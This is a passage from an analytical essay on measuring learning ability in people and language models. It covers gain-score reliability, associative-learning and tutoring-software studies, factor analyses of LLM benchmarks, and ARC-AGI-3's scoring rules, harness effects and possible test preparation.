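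Gain scores are a poor way to look for such a relation, though. Every test score contains some luck. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the luck from both tests. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't due to luck. If both tests have the same reliability and the same spread of scores, the reliability of the gain is

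$$\text{reliability of gain} = \frac{\text{reliability of each test} - r}{1 - r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the scores before and after practice. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.9, which is very good, and the two scores correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the gain is then 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, so half the variation in people's gains is luck. If the true correlation between learning and intelligence were 0.5, a researcher would find only about 0.35, even with a perfect intelligence test.

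Luck also causes a bias. Someone who was unlucky on the first test will probably do better on the second without having learned anything, so those who start low tend to look like good learners. If the test is too easy, those who start high look like poor learners because they have little room to improve, like System A, which started at 90 out of 100.

### Learning pairs of words

Kaufman and colleagues think the early studies failed to find a relation mainly because their learning tasks were easy. They gave two tasks to 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge. In the easier one, students saw 30 pairs of words, then had to type the second word of each pair when they saw the first. In the harder one, each of ten words had three partners, and the right one depended on whether the student had pressed A, B or C. Students went through four rounds of study and testing. In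 the last round, they remembered an average of 26 of the 30 pairs in the easier task and 19 of the 30 associations in the harder one.

The students also took tests of abstract patterns, verbal reasoning and mental rotation, which the researchers used to calculate a score for g. In the first round, both learning tasks correlated with g at only 0.19. In later rounds, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 for the easier task and 0.33 to 0.34 for the harder one. So difficulty made some difference, but less than one would expect if it alone explained the early failures.

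The difference between the tasks is much larger for gains. Calculated from the published figures, the gain from the first round to the last correlates with g at about 0.28 in the harder task and about 0.08 in the easier one. A researcher who measured only gains on the easier task would probably have agreed with Woodrow. The students who remembered most pairs at the start couldn't gain much because the maximum score was 30.

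After allowing for measurement error, Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between g and associative learning, compared with 0.48 for working memory and 0.38 for processing speed. An earlier study by Alexander and Smales, which combined several learning tasks, had found a correlation of 0.49 between g and learning. A correlation of 0.45 means that associative learning accounts for about 20% of the variation in g. Associative learning, working memory and processing speed together accounted for 40%, and each contributed something the other two didn't. Associative learning may therefore be one of several processes behind g, but it is clearly not the same thing as g.

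The ability to learn may be linked mainly to fluid intelligence. In *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking*, fluid intelligence predicted how well people learned words, with a standardized effect of 0.41. The effect of crystallized intelligence was 0.22, but this estimate was too uncertain to show that the effect was different from zero or smaller than that of fluid intelligence. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, Tamez, Myerson and Hale studied adults aged 30 to 80. Their data fitted a model in which working memory affects fluid intelligence through its effect on associative learning.

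But remembering which word goes with LAB is a small part of what people mean by learning. The students didn't have to work out a rule or get better at a skill, and nobody tested them a month later. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns skill at new tasks, so a strong correlation between g and word learning would still leave some doubt about whether g measures intelligence as he defines it.

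### Practice with tutoring software

Tutoring programs record every attempt that students make while they learn real skills, such as finding the area of a circle. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 sets of these records, covering mathematics, science and languages from primary school to college. At first, students in the lower half got about 55% of answers right, compared with 75% in the upper half. But both groups improved at nearly the same rate, by about 2.5 percentage points each time they practised a skill.

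The researchers avoided gain scores by fitting a curve to all of a student's attempts. For a question that needs one skill, the equation is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i + \beta_k + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which have no upper limit. The student's starting level is *θ_i*, and *β_k* is how easy the skill is at the start. The average learning rate is *δ*, while *δ_i* and *γ_k* adjust it for the student and the skill. *T* is the number of times the student has practised the skill. Surprisingly, *δ_i* hardly varied between students.

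The typical rate was 0.1 log-odds per opportunity. A student who starts at 55% is at 0.2 on this scale, and one who starts at 75% is at 1.1. The first student therefore needs about nine opportunities to reach the second student's starting level. By then, the second student will be at 88% if she has practised as much.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, repeated the analysis with records from more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. The records came from their employer, Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring program MATHia. They again found large differences in starting levels and what they regard as small differences in learning rates. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result for chemistry students at two-year colleges, using more than 612,000 interactions with an online course. Students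 with weaker mathematics knew less at the start but learned at almost the same rate as the others.

Students' learning rates differed more on some topics than on others. For areas of composite figures, the average rate in the replication was 0.16, and the middle half of the students were within 0.006 of one another. For the parts of quadrilaterals and parallelograms, the average was 0.45, and the middle half covered a range of 0.12. A student at the top of that range learned about 30% faster than one at the bottom. After five opportunities, roughly the number per skill in these data, the faster student would have gained 0.6 log-odds more. That difference is not negligible compared with the range of starting levels among the middle half, which was 0.75.

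Skycak's blog post *Critique of Paper* makes a more serious objection. Students usually read or hear an explanation before they start to practise. One student may learn a lot from it and need only a few problems, while another learns little and needs many. The equation can give both the same learning rate, because it includes what the first student learned from the explanation in her starting level. Lee (2026), in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, adds that the estimated rates are sensitive to the number of practice attempts in the records. This could matter a good deal if a program stops setting problems once a student has mastered a skill, because the fastest learners would then have the shortest records.

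These studies contradict the word-learning results less directly than they may seem to. Kaufman and colleagues gave every student the same few looks at the material and measured how much each one remembered. A tutoring program divides a subject into small skills, gives immediate feedback and lets students keep trying, all of which probably help slower learners most. Differences in learning ability may well be larger when the teaching is worse. The tutoring records also don't measure intelligence, so they can't show how learning rate correlates with g.

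In people, the common factor is related to learning, but how strongly depends on the task, the teaching and how researchers measure learning. A high score on a broad battery is moderate evidence that a person will learn quickly when left to work things out alone, and perhaps weak evidence that she will improve faster than others with a good tutor.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a team led by Ryan Burnell was the first to do this for language models, in 2023. The team found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% of the variation the tests shared and correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51.

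A larger analysis, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), soon found a dominant general factor. It used 12 tests and, by Krakauer's count, 591 models. Every test loaded positively on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81. But one factor alone didn't fit the data well, so they also needed a weaker one for a smaller group of tests. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call the general factor achievement instead of intelligence. They thought it resembled crystallized intelligence and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

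The newest analyses are from spring 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results collected by the company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer used scores that developers and outside testers published for models released between 2019 and 2025. His data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks.

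| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another set of results. It also finds up to three factors stronger than expected by chance, so the general factor doesn't explain everything the tests have in common.

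Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same regularity to put models on a single scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. Such an index can work well only if one number predicts much of a model's results, so its success would be some evidence of a common factor. But the method assumes a single scale and would produce a number for every model even if the scores depended on three unrelated abilities. The factor analyses are therefore better evidence than the index.

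Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialize. It accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. For four later models, on four of the benchmarks, the figure was 64%. These groups are very small, and four models are too few to establish anything. The later models also scored closer to full marks, which leaves less variation for a factor to explain.

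Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models improve at one skill at the expense of another. But the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and a model above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so Krakauer's figure is no evidence of a trade-off.

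The pairs of tests that still correlate positively after the subtraction are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with hard science questions (0.59), and school-level mathematics with short programming problems (0.53). These correlations may reflect narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in people, although 19 models is a small sample for finding them.

### Size, age and shared preparation

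The general factor appears to be stronger in language models than in people, for whom it usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores. This doesn't show that models have more general intelligence, because most samples mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones. The same problem would arise if a psychologist tested children aged between 4 and 16 and ignored their ages. Vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing scores would all correlate very strongly, and so would shoe size, because older children score higher on everything and have bigger feet. To study intelligence, psychologists compare children of the same age.

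Krakauer tries to correct for the models' age by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model is above or below the line. Release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks. After this correction, all ten correlations between benchmarks are still positive, but the general factor's share falls from 90% to 77%. So progress over time explains part of the general factor, but probably not most of it.

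This correction doesn't deal with size, because a developer may release a large model and a small one on the same day. If computing power accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on each of two tests, and nothing else connected them, the scores would correlate at 0.8, close to the average of 0.82 that Krakauer found among eight benchmarks. The assumption is plausible. In the Burnell analysis, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, pretraining compute explained nearly all the variation on MMLU and GSM8K once the models were equally prepared, so scores on the two tests must also correlate closely.

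Preparation can create a common factor too. If some developers train their models on tasks like those in popular benchmarks and others don't, the prepared models will score higher on all of those benchmarks. Most models have also learned from much of the same web text. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and to do well on known benchmarks, whereas nobody designs people to score well on tests.

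A larger model may get more out of each training example, so a supporter of batteries could reply that size is related to learning. But compute depends on the amount of training data as well as on the size of the model. A model can score high on the general factor by learning a lot from each page or by training on many more pages, and Chollet would call only the first efficient. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models and twelve benchmarks, finds that different skills benefit from different ways of using compute, so scale is not a single quantity with the same effect on every skill.

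A fairer analysis would compare models with similar compute, age and preparation, as psychologists compare children of the same age. A strong common factor in that group would be harder to explain by differences in scale. The sample might be small, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used.

### The kinds of learning that the factor could reflect

The common factor in these studies can't be continual learning. A factor describes how test-takers differ, and models with fixed weights don't differ in their ability to keep learning unless they have notes or some other outside memory. A model could therefore score far higher than the rest on the general factor and still forget a correction by the next day. The same tests might give a different factor if some models in the sample learned after release and others didn't.

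Pretraining is a much better candidate, and the factor probably reflects how much a model learned before release. That fits the word "achievement" and explains why compute matters so much. But the factor doesn't measure how efficiently the model learned, just as the size of someone's vocabulary doesn't show how many books she had to read to acquire it.

In-context learning is the hardest case to judge, because Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of fixed questions and don't measure whether a model improves with feedback. The closest evidence is perhaps the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but it tested further training, which changed the models' weights, rather than in-context learning. The older models scored lower at first but gained more from practice than the newer ones, so a low first score didn't predict a small gain. However, the experiment measured gains, and the newer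 models had probably already had much of the same practice, so the result doesn't show that high scorers are poor learners.

A direct test would resemble the Cambridge study. A researcher could take a few dozen models of similar age and compute, calculate the general factor from ordinary benchmarks, and then give each model several unfamiliar tasks with feedback after every attempt. Estimating each model's learning rate from a curve fitted to all its attempts would avoid the worst problems of gain scores. The tasks would have to be hard enough to prevent good models from finishing near full marks, which happened with the students on the easier word pairs. If the learning rates correlated with the factor at 0.9, an ordinary battery would be a good substitute for a test of learning in context. If the correlation were 0.45, as it was between g and associative learning in students, a tester would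 need both.

Even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't show that a single learning mechanism produces all of a model's scores. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) warn that a dimension along which members of a population differ is not the same as a process inside an individual. Suppose every model learned in exactly the same way and differed only in how much text it was trained on. The common factor would then be the amount of training text, even though every score depended on the learning mechanism. Dhar and colleagues, who deny that intelligence is a real property behind performance, can therefore accept every percentage in these studies.

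Kaufman and colleagues think that differences between individuals can provide a clue to which processes contribute to a trait. If a process contributes to a trait, people who differ in the process should also differ in the trait, although finding that they do doesn't prove that one causes the other. Psychologists can seldom go further with people, because they can't give a child a different way of learning and raise her again on the same books. Researchers can do almost exactly that with small models by training two on the same data with the same compute, changing only the learning method, and seeing whether the scores on all the tests move together.

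## What tests built to measure learning have shown

A tester can measure how well a finished model learns by giving it something to learn, rather than inferring this from a common factor in ordinary scores. The best-known AI test of this kind is Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. He published the first version in 2019, together with his argument that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. The test's record since then helps show whether they can raise scores on a test of learning in the same way.

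### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Suppose every first grid contains several grey outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same, except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second one.

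The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3*, its paper on the newest version, that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

The solver does need some knowledge. In the example, she has to see each outline as one object and understand the difference between inside and outside. The foundation tries to design tests that require only core knowledge of this sort. Its current list covers objects that persist and collide, basic geometry such as symmetry and enclosure, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

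### Scores on the first two versions

In 2020, 913 teams entered a public competition on ARC-AGI-1. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Language models grew much larger in those years and improved on most other benchmarks. The foundation says that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the test measured something that larger-scale pretraining didn't provide.

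Two methods raised scores in 2024. The first was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights using the few examples in a puzzle before answering it. The foundation gives this method's score in that year's competition as 53.5%, while the survey gives the winner's as 55.5%. The second was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o3 was the first of these to do well, scoring 87.5%, though the computing was very expensive.

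ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps or several rules at once, and people need about five minutes for each. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a fairly small model, artificial practice puzzles and test-time training. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Competition entries must run on limited computing power, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models.

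These gains come from both learning and preparation. Test-time training is literally learning, because the system changes in response to examples it has just received. Practice on artificial puzzles is preparation, and Chollet's formula would count that experience against the system. The foundation believes that developers of commercial models trained on such puzzles too, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. So the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. This is weaker evidence that it had practised on puzzles in bulk, because it could have learned the colour code from text about the public examples.

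An average person wouldn't score 100% on these puzzles either. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of version 1. Yet 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried each one. For version 2, the foundation kept a puzzle if at least two people solved it within two attempts. When the foundation says that humans can solve everything in its tests, it means that each item was solved by some people, not that any one person solved them all.

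### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object she controls or how to win. AI models are told only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

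In the earlier versions, the solver received all the evidence at the start. In this one, the solver has to collect it by making moves and also has to work out the goal. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random moves can sometimes complete, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

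The foundation keeps the other 110 games private. It uses 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. The remaining 55 are for its competition. The foundation says the private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, and it refuses to put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

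### How the score works

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took with the number in a human baseline.

$$\text{level score} = \left( \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}} \right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. It scores 0% on any level it doesn't complete.

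The 1% case can't happen on the official leaderboard, because testers save money by stopping a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human, when finishing the level would score 4%. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level where the model is stopped. But levels come in order, so a model that needs six times as many actions as the human on the second level never reaches the later ones, including any it might have played well.

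Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, earns 0.25 on the fourth by taking twice as many actions, and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The total score is the average over all games.

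The foundation changed two of the rules on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players at launch and is now a median. The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a second-best player might have been lucky. People who easily beat the baseline on every other level could also score below 100% because of one weak level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

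The higher cap affects what a perfect score means. ARC Prize says that an AI with 100% has at least matched the median human on every level. That was true under the old cap. Under the new one, a model that earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game can take 19% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. (The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would let a level score reach 132%, although the text beside it says 115%.)

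### Who counts as the human

The median leaves out many of the people who played, because testers rank only the players who completed each level. They then take the middle player, or the slower of the middle two, so with four or five finishers the third-place player sets the baseline.

ARC Prize has published the results of 342 attempts at the public games by members of the public, whom it paid about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Its table adds up to 145 attempts in which the player finished the game, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In cd82, two of 11 players got no further than the second of six levels, so neither could have scored more than 3/21, or 14%.

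The average human score must therefore be well below 100%, and is probably lower still on the private games. Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90% doesn't fit these figures. A score of 100% matches the performance of a fairly typical person among those who succeed. That is a reasonable standard for a game that a capable adult can learn, but "human level" suggests a score closer to the human average.

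Critics objected to the scoring as soon as the test appeared. On X, scaling01 complained that models were compared with the second-best player instead of an ordinary one, that the players had signed up to solve puzzles, and that squaring hides how many levels a model completes. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, made the same complaints. In *momom2's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its statistics to get the result it wanted, and added that the cap prevents the test from measuring superhuman play.

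Chollet replied that the formula is meant to discount brute force and to reward progress on the hard levels over success in the tutorial. He also called it fairly standard because it follows a robotics measure that combines whether a robot reaches its destination with how direct its route was. The robotics measure isn't squared, however. The foundation argues that without squaring, a model that takes twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which wouldn't separate mediocre players enough from good ones.

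The critics are right that squaring makes weak models look weaker, but the effect is limited. The average of a set of numbers can't be larger than the square root of the average of their squares, so a model's score without squaring could be at most about the square root of its published score. For the best model at launch, which scored 0.5%, that is no more than about 7%. Without squaring, the headline result would have been less dramatic, but models would still have been far behind people who finished the games.

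The April change only partly addressed the complaint about the second-best player. Just two people completed the last level of bp35, so the slower of them is the baseline under both the old rule and the new one.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores rose slowly for the first months and then very quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games under the foundation's own set-up, along with the highest each score could have been without squaring.

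| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score | Most it could be without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March, revised in April | 0.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | spring | 0.43% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | by July | 1.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 79% |

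The score differences among the models tested at launch are too small to mean much. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, while Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the ARC Prize Foundation's April figures, Opus 4.6 was ahead.

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% may no longer be the best score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave Astra's September results in late October, but developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. All three appear in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking by the Chinese news site IT之家 for the last week of November.

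ARC Prize attributes the gains to better reasoning. Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. It solved five games that no model had solved, four of them at or above the human level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra went further, writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

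### Two harnesses, two scores

On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize published a second result for the same model on the same games, 99.9%. The difference was the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and keeps its notes or memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface used for every model, and it carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's API to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and to condense a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

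Under the Standard harness, an AI player loses its reasoning after every move and has to start again from its notes. It can play well if the notes are good, but it spends a good deal of effort working out again what it knew a moment ago. ARC Prize's results, given here with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars, show the effect.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
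|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra needs a lot of reasoning to do well with the Standard harness, but the amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to keep, so the adapter presumably helped mostly by keeping the conversation itself.

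OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed Sol solving all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but probably on different games. OpenAI wrote that its scores had "tripled", and 38.3% is about three times Sol's 13.3% on the easier public games but nearly five times 7.8%.

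Chollet mostly conceded the point. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He said that letting companies use different settings makes comparisons less even, but that he could accept this if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets his condition on availability because any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score side by side.

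The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, because both models used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. For comparing Astra with people, its score with the adapter seems fairer, because the human players kept their train of thought between moves.

Custom harnesses raise scores even more, but make them less informative about the model. Researchers at Duke University built one with three of the public games in view. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The harness's strategies evidently suited some games and not others. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules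 as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. They used a second Anthropic model to rerun the games on which the first did badly, and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The work is interesting mainly because Astra later did something similar without the harness. ARC Prize had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models.

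### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure covers the levels Astra completed in the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter. R&D World also reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Astra scored far lower in the Standard run, which neither figure covers.

Astra may have saved moves by planning better as well as by learning faster. The foundation's data help to separate the two for people, because they include an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the game. Suppose that number is 12 for some level, and the median first-time player takes 20. She has used about eight extra moves on learning the game or on detours. An AI that finishes in 13 has used only one. That would be remarkably fast learning if the game were new to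 the AI, but one would expect the same result from a player who already knew the rules.

The move count also leaves out how much each game costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game if Astra played each one once. The human players got through about nine games a session, so the foundation paid them around $14 a game, plus $5 for a win. Computing prices may well fall quickly, but for now Astra is more efficient than people only in the number of moves it uses.

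### Practice with this kind of game

If these games were really unfamiliar to Astra and Opus 5, their scores are the best evidence so far that AI can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. The private games support this interpretation, because the models can't have memorized unpublished games and the designers made them different from the public ones. A better harness can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% either, because Sol and Astra used the same one.

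But developers could have prepared their models for games like these. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Annotators could have labelled good reasoning, useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploration. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and there is no direct evidence that it trained Opus 5 this way. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the foundation had published three preview games in July 2025, and models released over the following months still scored almost nothing.

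The most useful outside evidence comes from Witness, a private test made up of interactive puzzle games, by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

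Opus 5 could state the rules of that puzzle before its first move and had nothing left to discover, so Witness was measuring what the model already knew. The same may be true of many ARC-AGI-3 levels. Astra's score of 96.7% with its reasoning turned off is also ambiguous, because either a very fast learner or a very experienced player could achieve it.

TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at its release on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which covers many kinds of task. The model it replaced had the same score. Astra did better on long knowledge tasks and hallucinated less, but got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long inputs. Supporters of learning tests can argue that ARC-AGI-3 measured an improvement in learning that the index did not capture, while sceptics can argue that a general improvement in learning should have raised at least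 some of those other scores, and that Astra just got better at games. The sceptics' explanation is simpler, but the index includes few tasks that a model has to learn from scratch, so it would probably have missed a real improvement.

Testers could help separate these possibilities by running Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released before the full set of games existed, with its reasoning and conversation kept between moves. If it scored well, the low scores at launch were largely an effect of the harness, and special practice would account for less of the later improvement. If it stayed near zero, the later models must have improved through practice or better general reasoning. Testing them on new kinds of games that no developer had seen could then show which of the two was responsible.

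A test of learning can have the same faults as a test of skill. Once developers know what kind of thing a model will have to learn, they can teach it that kind of thing in advance. They needed about five years to do this for ARC-AGI-1 and little more than one for ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, although nobody knows how much of the rise came from such preparation.

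### What the games leave out

Even if nobody prepared the models for it, ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of learning. A person can finish most of the games in a few minutes. Every game is turn-based, has a few fixed rules and clearly signals success at the end of each level. Of the six kinds of learning that Burnell and colleagues list, the games mostly involve forming concepts and learning from the results of one's own actions. They don't test learning a language, learning by watching someone else, improving a skill over weeks of practice or remembering anything the next day.

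The test may also measure abilities other than learning. People see a picture on a screen, but a language model typically receives 4,096 numbers, one for each cell. The information is identical, as ARC Prize says, but interpreting the numbers as a scene is a separate difficulty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3.

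The foundation disagrees that perception is the obstacle. Its proof is that Opus 4.6 solved tr87 through the usual interface with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run its own Python code on past frames, and a program can find the objects in a grid of numbers even when a model reading the numbers can't. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could see the game unaided. If perception was a large part of the problem, some of the rise in scores may have come from models that read grids better but learn no faster than before.

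### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. In its March 2026 paper, the foundation wrote that beating ARC-AGI-3 would require matching human action efficiency on average across all the private games. Astra's score of 99.9% practically meets that standard on the 55 semi-private games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and praises how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

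Even so, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, who founded the organization with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That position follows from the word "any" in the definition, because games on a grid are only one family of skills. A system could learn all of them as fast as people do and still be slow to learn something else. ARC Prize had also said in advance that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it would need new versions as that gap changed.

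ARC Prize treats failure on its games as proof that a system isn't AGI, but doesn't treat success as proof that it is. When models scored around 1% or less, it published its data on human players, wrote that we do not yet have AGI, and called the data "the receipt". The position is consistent, and a doctor may likewise take one abnormal result as proof of illness without taking one normal result as proof of health. But a doctor can usually say which further results would be enough. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its definition how many kinds of skill a system must learn before the evidence is sufficient, and a person who can finish these games can also learn to drive a car or speak Portuguese.

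## How to count what a system knew before the test

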